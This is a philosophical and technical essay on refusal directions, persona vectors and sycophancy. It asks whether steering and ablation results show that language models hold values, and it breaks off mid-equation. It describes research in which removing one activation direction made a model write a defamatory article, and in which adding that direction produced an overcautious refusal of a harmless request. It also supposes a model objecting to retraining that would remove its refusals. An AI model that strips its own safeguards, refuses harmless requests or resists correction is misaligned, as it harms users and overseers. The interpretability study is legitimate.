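# Refusal directions, sycophancy and persona vectors as evidence of what a language model values

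## How a trait is found and changed inside a language model

Developers train large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to write a defamatory article about a US president, and it refused. They then erased one component of the model's internal activity and repeated the request, and it wrote the article. Conversely, when they added the corresponding component to the activity of Google's Gemma 7B, that model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

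The component linked to refusal is a direction in the model's activity. Researchers have found similar directions for sycophancy (when a model agrees with or flatters a user instead of saying what it otherwise would) and for character traits such as malice. A direction may control whether a model refuses to help with harm, but whether the model therefore cares about harm depends partly on what caring is and partly on what such experiments measure.

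### From text to activations

A model computes with numbers, so a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and gives each one a numeric ID. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of the word "cat", which might become token 1777. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

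Each layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a smaller network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the result at each token separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each computes an update and adds it to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write one layer's work as

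$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the same vector between the attention update and the MLP update. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.) The numbers in the stream at one layer for one token make up an activation, and in current models an activation typically has several thousand of them.

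Because each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, a researcher can add another vector and the later layers will process it along with everything else. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a request can carry information about the whole request. Researchers often measure activations there, just before the model begins its reply.

### The assistant as a trained character

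Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. That text contains many kinds of speaker, and the model learns to write in the voice of any of them. Post-training then uses curated conversations and feedback on the model's answers to make it play a helpful, honest and harmless assistant by default. A persona is the character a model plays in a conversation, whether this assistant or another that the user or the circumstances bring out.

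Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training ties a model only loosely to the assistant persona, and that some conversations, such as those with emotionally vulnerable users, move it away from that persona. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a person using an AI assistant is talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates. If so, we might learn about the character from a direction for kindness or malice, but rather little about the network that generates it.

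### Directions

Most work on inner traits relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a feature such as sentiment or truthfulness as a direction, and that an activation's position along that direction gives the feature's strength. If an activation had only two numbers, it would be a point on a sheet of graph paper, and a direction would be a line across the sheet. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

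Braun distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features work this way, from a strong version, that all or nearly all do. The evidence favours the weak version. Probing and steering experiments support it for a range of features, but other features lie on curved surfaces. In some small networks, different distances along one line represent different things, so moving further along the line can change what is represented instead of strengthening it.

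Researchers look for directions rather than individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models encode more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. If that is right, a change along one direction can also affect other features. Braun cites a finding of this kind, in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

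### Difference in means

A common way to find a direction starts with two sets of examples: $D^+$, which show the trait, and $D^-$, which do not. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$d = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for example $x$, and $|D^+|$ and $|D^-|$ are the numbers of examples in the two sets. The subtraction tends to cancel whatever varies in the same way within both sets, such as topic or wording, and leaves whatever differs between them, including differences the researcher did not intend. If the harmful requests also happened to be shorter, the result would partly track length.

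Arditi and colleagues computed this difference from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which gave them one candidate direction for each layer at each of several token positions. Using separate examples, they then kept the candidate that was best at suppressing refusal when removed and producing it when added, while changing little else. They therefore selected the direction they report partly for its effect on behaviour. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used the same formula to look for directions for sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

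A two-dimensional example shows what one can do with such a direction. Suppose the activations average (3, 1) for examples with the trait and (1, 1) for the others. The difference in means is (2, 0). Dividing it by its length, 2, gives the unit direction (1, 0), which has length one. Now suppose a new activation is (2.5, 0.7).

| Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the position along the direction | 2.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 | 2.5 |
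| Remove the direction (ablation) | (2.5, 0.7) − 2.5 × (1, 0) | (0, 0.7) |
| Add the difference (steering) | (2.5, 0.7) + (2, 0) | (4.5, 0.7) |

The reading of 2.5 is closer to the average of 3 for examples with the trait than to the average of 1 for examples without it, so this activation looks like one that has the trait. Ablation lowers the reading to 0, which is below both averages, so an ablated activation differs from an ordinary one without the trait. Adding the difference raises the reading to 4.5, well above the average for examples with the trait. Both operations can put a model into states that it seldom or never reaches by itself, which may be partly why strong steering degrades a model's writing.

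### Steering and ablation

Steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the trait. Ablation replaces $h$ with $h - (h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$, where $\hat d$ is the unit direction and $h \cdot \hat d$ is the component of $h$ along it. Both methods work while the model runs, without retraining.

Steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to cause the behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at a single layer but ablated the direction at every layer and every token, because otherwise a later layer could have added the component back into the residual stream.

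Results are often less clear than in the yoga case. Braun reports that the effect of a steering vector varies by input, and that for some inputs it is negligible or the opposite of what was intended. A null result from ablation is also hard to interpret, because a model may store the same information in more than one place.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from activations. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ from an activation $h$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The weights form a direction that researchers can use for steering. For example, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to score how strongly a model preferred each task. It then trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict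 that score from the activation at the end of the task's description.

A probe can succeed by picking up something that merely correlates with the property, and a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. Even a probe that passes this check is limited evidence. Barez and colleagues accept probing as evidence that a model encodes a property, but not that the model uses it.

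Difference in means and probing both require the researcher to name the trait in advance. Sparse autoencoders do not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $z$ lists how active each dictionary feature is and $D(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The right-hand term penalises activity in $z$, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily, and so pushes most features to zero. Researchers, or language models working for them, then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name such as "flattery". The name is a guess until someone tests it, for instance by steering along the feature. The dictionary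 also depends on choices made in training, and a single concept may end up split across several features.

### Reading, changing and valuing

Three claims about a trait are easily confused, but each needs its own evidence: that researchers can read the trait from a model's activations, that changing the corresponding direction changes the model's behaviour, and that the model values something.

The best direction for reading a trait can differ from the best direction for changing it. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the length of a text shifts both numbers by the same amount. The second number carries no information about the trait, but a good probe will subtract it from the first to cancel the effect of length, and so will read along (1, −1). Steering along (1, −1) would push the second number down, although the two groups have the same average there. Sadeghi and Becker (2026),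 in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested for this difference in three chat models. They tried a range of directions between the difference in means and a direction that corrects for variation within each group, and set the steering strengths so that every direction disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions nearer to the difference in means than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

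Successful steering does not show that a model ordinarily relies on the direction. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) describes a direction for good and bad outcomes in a maze task. Steering along it changed what the model did, but removing it barely weakened the effect of the natural cues. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

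We need an account of what valuing is before we can conclude that a model values something from the fact that its behaviour can be changed. A spell-checker, for example, flags "recieve" in every document. An engineer can read from its memory which words it will flag, and can edit its word list to change them, but nobody concludes from this that the program cares about spelling. The spell-checker shows a behavioural regularity, which is a reliable pattern in what a system does, whether or not the system cares about anything.

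Here, valuing something means holding that it matters, which takes more than reliably acting as if it did. Philosophers disagree about what more it takes, and Zhang's *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand* lists accounts based on desire, judgment, emotion and combinations of these. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) gives the example of someone who values a romantic partnership. This person will make sacrifices for it, be moved by the partner's ups and downs, and give the partner's needs special weight when deciding what to do. On one conception the paper describes, valuing is just having such dispositions, while on the other it is an inner state that represents the thing as valuable and causes the dispositions.

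A language model falls somewhere between the spell-checker and the partner. Unlike a spell-checker, it can give reasons for a refusal and weigh them against other considerations in writing, but a model that has learned from human text could perhaps do all of this without anything mattering to it. Evidence from inside the model seems to offer a way to settle whether anything does. The refusal direction appears to be compact, meaning that the representation is confined to one direction or a few, and causally central, meaning that the model normally produces its refusals through it. There are three main views of what such a finding would show.

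The finding that subtracting a single direction can abolish refusal can be interpreted in three ways. On the first, it supports the claim that the model has values, because valuing seems to need an inner cause such as a state that registers harm and normally brings about the refusal. On the second, it counts against the claim, because a disposition that can be removed so simply looks more like a switch than a concern connected to the rest of what an agent thinks and does. On the third, the inner mechanism does not settle the matter, because a system has values if attributing them best explains its behaviour across a wide range of actual and possible circumstances. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this test to beliefs, desires and intentions.

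## The case that a compact inner representation supports attributing values

According to representationalism, a desire is an internal state that causes behaviour because of its content. For example, when someone who wants tea puts the kettle on, their desire has the content that they drink tea, and it causes the action because it has that content. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, cite an estimate that probably most philosophers of mind hold some form of this view about belief. If the view is also right about desire, behaviour alone cannot show what a system wants, and findings about the internal states that produce the behaviour are the right kind of evidence. On accounts that base valuing on desire, those findings would also be evidence about what the system values.

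### Fodor's conditions

Jerry Fodor, a leading representationalist, set three conditions for states to count as beliefs and desires, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote:

- The states are "semantically evaluable". A belief can be true or false, and a desire can be satisfied or not.
- They have causal powers.
- The "implicit generalizations of commonsense belief/desire psychology" are largely true of them. For example, someone who wants something and believes that a certain action will bring it about tends to take that action.

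Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these conditions to language agents, programs that wrap a language model in software which stores observations, goals and plans as text. One agent in a simulated town was described as having the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into its plan. The goal was an English sentence in a file, so anyone could read what it was, and the file helped cause the behaviour. It is harder to judge whether directions meet the conditions, because nobody wrote down what they represent.

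The causal powers condition is the easiest to meet, since altering a refusal direction or persona vector changes what a model does. But representationalists also hold that a desire acts because of its content. Steering alone cannot show that a vector works this way, since the vector can change behaviour regardless of what it represents.

It is less clear that a direction can be true, false or satisfied. Alone, it resembles the word "harmful" with no mention of what is harmful. The activation for a particular request is a better candidate. If it lies far along the refusal direction, we could read it as "this request is harmful", which is true or false, or as "refuse this request", which the model may or may not carry out. Gemma's claim that yoga could be dangerous fits both readings. The added vector may have made the model misjudge yoga, or it may only have made the model refuse, since a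 model that starts a refusal usually goes on to give a reason.

A persona vector for malice raises a different problem, because it seems more like a tendency to form desires of a certain kind than a desire. A malicious character wants particular things, such as a rival's failure, but no single outcome would satisfy malice itself.

A compact inner representation may do better on the condition about common-sense psychology. We expect malicious people to give bad advice and to enjoy other people's setbacks, and if adding one vector produced that whole pattern, we could describe its effects well in common-sense terms. The evidence is thinner for refusal. A model that wanted to avoid helping with harm would decline harmful requests, but it would also stop halfway through a harmless-looking task if it learned that the task had a harmful purpose. A state that produced only refusals would match very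 little of what we expect from a desire.

### Discrete states

Philosophers disagreed about whether a neural network could contain beliefs and desires long before chat models existed. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that networks of one kind could not. Folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, treats beliefs and desires as separate states, each of which has a meaning and can be active or inactive on a given occasion. They called this assumption propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, but go because of only one of them, and we assume that there is a fact about which one it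 was.

They then trained a small network to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more, "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but no identifiable part of the second network held the extra proposition. In such a network, they argued, it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition helped cause a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works this way, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but they took no position on whether it does.

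They also conceded that a network might store propositions separately in some covert code, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to show that such a code was likely.

A direction that researchers can find, read and remove looks like part of such a code. Ablating the refusal direction resembles Henry's lapse because it removes one thing and leaves most of the rest. Ablation also makes the question about Alice meaningful, because researchers can check whether a particular refusal still occurs without the direction. The same procedure finds a refusal direction in models from different developers. Ramsey and colleagues, by contrast, argued that the many possible networks that store "dogs have fur" need not have anything in common that a theory of networks could describe.

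Ramsey and colleagues had considered a similar reply, that a belief is a pattern of activity across the hidden units. They answered that beliefs can last for years, while a pattern of activity lasts only as long as the network is processing the input. They also argued that a belief could not be a lasting tendency to produce the pattern, because nobody could separate one such tendency from the others in their network. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) makes the same distinction, placing passing states in a network's activations and lasting ones in its weights. Ablation partly answers Ramsey and colleagues, since it blocks one tendency and leaves most of the others in place.

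The separation is less clean than it looks, however, since Arditi and colleagues selected the direction partly for having few side effects.

The refusal direction may also come too late in the process to reveal why a model refuses. A model might refuse to forge a medical record because a patient could be hurt, or because forgery is illegal. If both considerations lead to refusal through the same direction, removing it stops the refusal in either case, so the experiment cannot show which one led the model to refuse. Similarly, the nerve signals that moved Alice's legs would not explain why she took her trip. Folk psychology requires a separate state for each reason. Some experiments suggest that refusal involves several directions. These might be the separate states, but only if they correspond to different reasons.

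### Whether the state has a content

A discrete cause of behaviour must also represent something to count as a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet the central requirement of each of the main theories of what makes an inner state a representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using probes on its activations, researchers could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. The table compares their evidence with what we can say about the refusal direction.

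| Theory | Requirement | Evidence from language models | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | The state carries information about the world | Probes read the board from Othello-GPT's activations | It separates harmful from harmless requests |
| Causal | The state helps to produce behaviour | Editing the represented board changes the predicted moves | Adding or removing it changes refusals |
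| Structural | Relations among states mirror relations among things | From examples of colour codes for reds, GPT-3 could work out codes for blues | A single direction can mirror only an order, such as from less to more harmful |
| Teleosemantic | A selection process gave the state its function | Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error | Post-training favours refusing certain requests, which leaves open what the state tracks |

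The teleosemantic theory leaves the most room for doubt. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of toads, which evolved perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states caught more flies. On the account they report, the states represent small, dark, moving objects, although the toad needs flies. Post-training could similarly have produced a state that represents the typical wording of requests that trainers wanted the model to refuse, rather than their harmfulness.

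They also discuss Fodor's requirement that representations take part in recognisable reasoning, for which the evidence is mixed. Some researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules to get from the board to its moves, which looks less like reasoning than using a few general principles would.

Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that language models have desires. They also require robust dispositions to act, because a system could represent the world in detail and still behave too erratically for any desire to explain what it does. They are most concerned that a small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does. If a representation does not guide behaviour consistently across prompts, even a representationalist may deny that it is a belief or a desire.

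Goldstein and Levinstein consider two ways a language model could have desires even though its apparent goals vary between conversations. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the variation, though refusals seldom please the user who made the request. Coding agents are better evidence of desires because they pursue a goal over many steps and change their plans when something fails. But users set those goals, and each session starts afresh. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have desires. They expect representationalists to settle the question more easily than interpretationists, who judge by behaviour, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states.

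### A concept is not yet a desire

The main objection to this case is that a model can represent refusal or malice without wanting anything, because desiring something takes more than having a concept of it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of understanding and holds that a model shows the most basic kind, conceptual understanding, when it forms features as directions.

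Chalmers points out that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to establish which proposition it represents. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the proposition, we may not know the system's attitude to it, because a system that represents a war may believe that the war has happened or may have it as a goal. Similarly, a direction for malice could be active because the model has recognised malice in a user's message, or because the character it is playing wants someone to suffer.

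Researchers have started to address the first gap. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) aims to decode whole propositions from activations, such as "Greg works as a nurse". This is closer to finding beliefs than to finding desires, and Chalmers observes that such research has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

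A defender can reply that steering distinguishes a desire from a concept. If the refusal direction represented only the concept of refusal, strengthening it should have made Gemma write about refusal, but Gemma refused instead. This reply is weaker for a language model than it would be for an animal, because a language model acts by producing text. If strengthening the concept of malice makes malicious text more likely, that will look much like strengthening a desire.

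A better test would use cases where the concept of refusal should be active but the model isn't refusing, such as when it summarises a story about a clerk who turns down a bribe. If the refusal direction is inactive there but active when the model itself refuses, it represents more than the concept. It might still be an instruction to refuse that doesn't reflect any desire to do so.

Chalmers also suggests a broader sense of "goal", in which even a thermostat has goals, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. A refusal direction could belong to a goal in this sense without our having to decide whether the model has a mind. But a thermostat does not value warmth, so a defender who uses only this sense of "goal" is no longer claiming that the model has values.

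### Representing something as good or bad

According to evaluative theories of desire, a desired object seems good to whoever desires it, and nothing seems good to the thermostat. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw was off, though he saw nothing good in having it on. *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* (Hawkins, 2008) contrasts such urges with ordinary desire, in which the object seems good and acting on the desire therefore makes sense to the person.

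Hawkins distinguishes between something seeming good and believing that it is good. An exhausted mother may briefly want to drown her crying baby without ever believing that it would be good. Toddlers want things before they have the concept "good". Hawkins therefore proposes that a desire is an evaluative impression, a feeling that some response fits an object, as drinking fits sweet juice. The impression can persist despite a contrary belief, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

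On this theory, a refusal direction would have to present helping as bad or refusing as fitting. A bare push towards refusal would be like Quinn's urge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly distinguish being attracted to something from merely being disposed to pursue it. They suggest that a language agent might count as attracted when its disposition comes from reasoning towards its basic goals, but not when it has another source, as when a drug hijacks a person's desires. An experimenter's vector also bypasses that reasoning, so the yoga refusal is poor evidence of attraction. Refusals that a model produces without such intervention are better cases to study.

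Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, makes a similar distinction using research on the brain. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of pains, emotions and desires. When a hiker sees a grizzly bear, the brain's appraisal of the danger produces an urge to flee and, separately, negative valence. Carruthers argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism, in degrees and without concepts. Valence helps the organism compare options, learn from outcomes that are better or worse than expected, and direct attention.

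According to a rival theory, imperativism, valence is a command about the experience itself, such as "less of this!" Carruthers objects that people stare at gruesome accidents, although a command to have less of the experience should make them look away. Brain research also locates valence mainly outside the networks that plan and control action, which is not where one would expect to find commands.

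Researchers identified the refusal direction by its effect on refusing, so the evidence so far makes it look more like the urge to flee than like valence. To resemble valence, it would have to affect how a model weighs its options, including in tasks where refusing is not an option.

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk on what an AI system would need in order to feel good or bad, Butlin contrasts two kinds of game-playing program. AlphaGo, which plays Go, has a network that scores possible future positions, and those scores influence its choice of move. A deep Q-network outputs a score for each available action. Butlin compares these final scores to feelings of motivation, because they end the evaluation and do not feed into further thought. A preference vector, which predicts which of two tasks a model will choose, may be a better place to look for evaluation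 than a refusal direction.

Even a state that represents its object as good may not be a value. The mother in the example desires to drown her child but does not value doing so, and Hawkins notes that her thoughts disturb her while she has the desire. Her reaction shows what she values, so anyone looking for a model's values would also have to examine how it responds to its own inclinations.

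## The case that a compact inner representation counts against genuine valuing

The mother who is disturbed by her own urge wants something she does not value. Philosophers who try to say what valuing adds to wanting often look at how a want relates to the rest of a person's mind. If they are right to do so, the compactness of a refusal direction might count against the claim that a model has values, even though it seemed to favour that claim.

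### What valuing adds to wanting

Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) compares drug addicts who have the same craving. One hates his addiction and struggles against it, although he always loses. Another never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. Both may also want to abstain, but only the first has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a desire that a particular one of his desires be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls the second addict a wanton. A wanton may be clever and plan carefully how to get the drug, but he does not care which of his desires he acts on.

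A third addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. His case suggests a test for language models. A model that endorsed its own refusals would need some state directed at the tendency to refuse, and that state should affect its behavior when the tendency is at risk. For instance, the model might object on learning that further training would remove its refusals. A model without any such state could have the same refusal direction. The speed of a refusal doesn't show whether the model endorses it, because Frankfurt allows that some people are kind without effort or forethought when they want to be kind.

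In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that second-order desires are still only desires, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask, but Watson finds this arbitrary. The objection also applies to models. If researchers found a direction for approving of refusal, it would be just another direction, and we would still need a reason to treat it as the model's own view.

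On Watson's account, a want counts as a value because of its source and its role, never because of its content alone. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet place no value on the injury, not even a small one that other considerations outweigh. Watson therefore distinguishes an agent's valuational and motivational systems. The valuational system consists of the considerations that combine with factual beliefs to produce a judgment about what to do all things considered. The motivational system consists of the considerations that move the agent to act. The two largely overlap, but a kleptomaniac's desire to steal operates independently of his judgment. By this standard, a direction that represents harm would reflect a value only if its influence came from the model's overall judgment about what to do.

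Watson's remarks on upbringing raise a worry about chat models. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong may recoil from it, call it wicked and feel guilty at the thought, while seeing no justification for staying married. His attitude sounds like a value, but it persists whatever he judges. Post-training could produce refusals of this kind, complete with the moral language. A refusal that comes from training could still express a value, since Watson's complaint is about attitudes that rest solely on acculturation, and people presumably also come to agree with some of what their parents taught them. But agreement may not be enough. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson concedes that neither Frankfurt's account nor his own deals with indoctrination. The citizens of *Brave New World* might endorse all their desires because they were conditioned to do so.

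*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) describes Michael Bratman as developing the ideas of both Frankfurt and Watson. Bratman emphasises policies about what to count as a reason. A review of his *Structures of Agency* discusses a policy of not treating a desire for revenge as a reason. The desire may stay just as strong, but the person leaves it out when deciding what to do. Bratman holds that people can govern themselves in this way without constantly reflecting on their motives, though the reviewer could not see exactly how the policies make this possible. Bratman's *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) gives plans a similar role. They settle some questions in advance, raise others about how to carry out the plan, and rule out some of the possible answers.

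A model's equivalent of such a policy would have to shape what the model does throughout a task. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to cut its costs. A policy of giving no weight to savings that endanger patients would affect which options the agent considered and how it looked for alternatives, and would still do so the following week. A direction that only produced a refusal after someone proposed a dangerous saving would be more like a veto at the last step.

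Samuel Scheffler gives the most demanding account. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he writes that valuing something normally involves believing it is valuable, being vulnerable to various emotions about it, experiencing those emotions as merited, and treating certain facts about it as reasons for action. He told 3:AM, in *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value*, that this rules out the view that valuing is simply a kind of desiring or believing. He also sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to survive. A clerk who values patients' safety will refuse to forge a medical record, be dismayed if a colleague forges one, and see a reason to correct it. An inner state of a model could play this role only if it also affected how the model responded to harm that nobody had asked it to cause. The emotional part is the hardest to establish, because it is unclear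 whether anything in a language model is an emotion rather than a representation of one.

### The argument from easy removal

On each account a value has connections elsewhere in the mind, whether to attitudes towards one's own desires, to judgments, to plans or to emotions. This suggests an argument against attributing values to a model on the strength of a refusal direction:

1. Valuing ties many capacities together.
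2. If someone can remove a trait while most of the model's other abilities survive, the trait has few ties to those abilities.
3. Such a trait is therefore more like a reflex or a switch than a value.

A doctor who numbs a patient's leg can stop the knee-jerk reflex without changing what the patient knows or cares about. Ablating the refusal direction looks similar, since it suppresses refusal and changes little else.

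The first step is broadly right, but philosophers disagree about which ties are essential. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, describes Rafael, who thinks that professional athletes earn too much and that spectators waste their time. Yet during the 2008 European football championship, he plans his time around the matches, feels frustrated when Spain scores against Germany in the final, and thinks his frustration is appropriate. When asked, he still says that following football isn't worthwhile. Kubala concludes that he values football without believing it valuable. People can also judge something good without being moved by it, which is why, Kubala notes, Watson himself decided by 1987 that he had confused valuing with judging good. So neither the presence nor the absence of fluent moral judgments proves whether a model values anything.

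Rafael still has the emotions and the reasons, so his case removes only part of Scheffler's list. It is hard to know how much of the list a machine could lack and still value something. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend attributing some mental states to language models in *Deflating Deflationism*. They point out that a feature may always accompany a state in humans without being essential to it. For example, people typically feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it is debatable whether a creature that never felt this discomfort would have no beliefs. Similarly, emotion may be essential to valuing, or it may only be how humans do it.

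The second step is the weakest because it confuses abilities with attitudes. Suppose a woman stops valuing opera. We would expect her to lose her excitement about premieres, her disappointment at cancelled performances and her habit of planning holidays around a festival, but to keep her arithmetic and her Italian. If a model keeps its general abilities when researchers ablate the refusal direction, that is also what we would expect if it had lost a value.

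A thought experiment of Scheffler's better shows what should change. He asks readers to imagine knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their own deaths. He thinks many projects, such as the search for a cure for cancer, would probably come to matter less to the people pursuing them, in that their reasons for continuing might seem weaker, their emotional investment might fade, and they might become less convinced that the work was worthwhile. If the refusal direction carried a value, ablating it should also change several things besides refusal. The model might rate the same harm as less serious, stop volunteering warnings about it, and stop treating it as a drawback when making plans. A test of general knowledge or coding would not detect these changes.

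Neither of the obvious results of ablating the direction would establish the argument. If refusal and the related attitudes all changed together, the direction would be richly connected after all. If only refusal stopped, the direction would not itself be a value, but the model might still have a value that could no longer affect its behavior. To justify the comparison with a switch, we would also have to find that the model had no such group of attitudes before the ablation. Experiments that separate a model's representation of harm from its refusals are relevant to whether it did.

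Even if the first two steps held, the comparison with a reflex would need more support. A reflex may be easy to abolish, but it differs from a value mainly because it does not respond to reasons. A patient's leg kicks whether or not the patient thinks it should. Removing a model's refusals does not test whether they responded to reasons beforehand. The yoga refusal does look like a reflex, but the experimenters forced it, much as a surgeon with an electrode could presumably force a movement in a patient who has ordinary values.

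### Patients whose motives a drug has changed

A defender of model values can also reply that human motives depend on particular mechanisms. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, which activate the brain's dopamine receptors. Some patients then develop impulse-control disorders, such as pathological gambling, compulsive buying, binge eating or hypersexuality. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, a review of the research, identifies these drugs as the strongest risk factor but describes the mechanism as still poorly understood.

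*The role of dopamine in risk taking* gives estimates of 1.7% to 6.1% for pathological gambling among people with Parkinson's, compared with a lifetime rate of roughly 0.9% to 2.5% in the general public. The difference is surprising because doctors generally describe these patients as cautious, rigid and uninterested in novelty. For impulse-control disorders as a whole, *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) reports estimates from 2.6% to 34.8%, a range too wide to support any single figure.

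Much of the evidence is observational. *Impulse-Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, a review by Molde, Moussavi and colleagues (2018), pooled 14 case-control studies with 2,371 patients and 2,168 healthy people. Comparing patients with healthy people cannot alone separate the effect of the drug from that of the disease. Studies that look at the drugs directly have mixed results. *Neuropsychiatric Symptoms in Clinically Defined Parkinson's Disease* reports one that linked the disorders to dopamine agonists (p = 0.003) and another that found no correlation.

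If a new medicine causes a careful man to gamble away his savings, his family does not infer that he never valued financial security. A chemical change can stop someone from acting on a value he really had. Similarly, we should not infer that a model never valued avoiding harm merely because a small intervention stops it from refusing.

But the comparison does not show that human values are compact. A dopamine agonist acts on more than one pathway in the brain, so it is much less targeted than ablating one direction. Even by the highest estimate, about 94% of patients do not become pathological gamblers. The risk is greater for those who are already fairly impulsive or have a history of drug or alcohol abuse, which suggests that the effect depends on the person's other traits and history.

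The drug may also change what patients are moved to do without changing what they value. In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, Gatto and Aldinio (2019) describe the key symptom as failure to resist an impulse or temptation that is ultimately harmful. This is close to Watson's description of the kleptomaniac. If a patient thinks gambling is ruining him and tries to stop, his effort shows that he still has his old values.

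A sceptic about model values can use this point by asking whether an ablated model shows any sign of conflict. A model that wrote the defamatory article but kept adding warnings, or criticised the article when asked about it later, would resemble the patient, while one that showed no conflict would be more like Frankfurt's wanton. But ablating the direction throughout the model might suppress signs of reluctance as well as the refusal. A fairer test would be to restore the direction after the model had written the article and then ask it to assess what it wrote.

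### Where many considerations meet

Different reasons for refusing to forge a medical record may act through the same refusal direction, which might be where many considerations combine shortly before the model answers. Similarly, a jury may weigh evidence for a week and then deliver a one-word verdict. Preventing the foreman from saying "guilty" would end convictions without revealing how the jury reached its verdicts. This possibility makes it hard to find the model's reasons in the direction itself, but it helps to answer the argument from easy removal.

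To make this more precise, let $r$ be the activation's position along the refusal direction. In a simple convergence model,

$$r = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n$$

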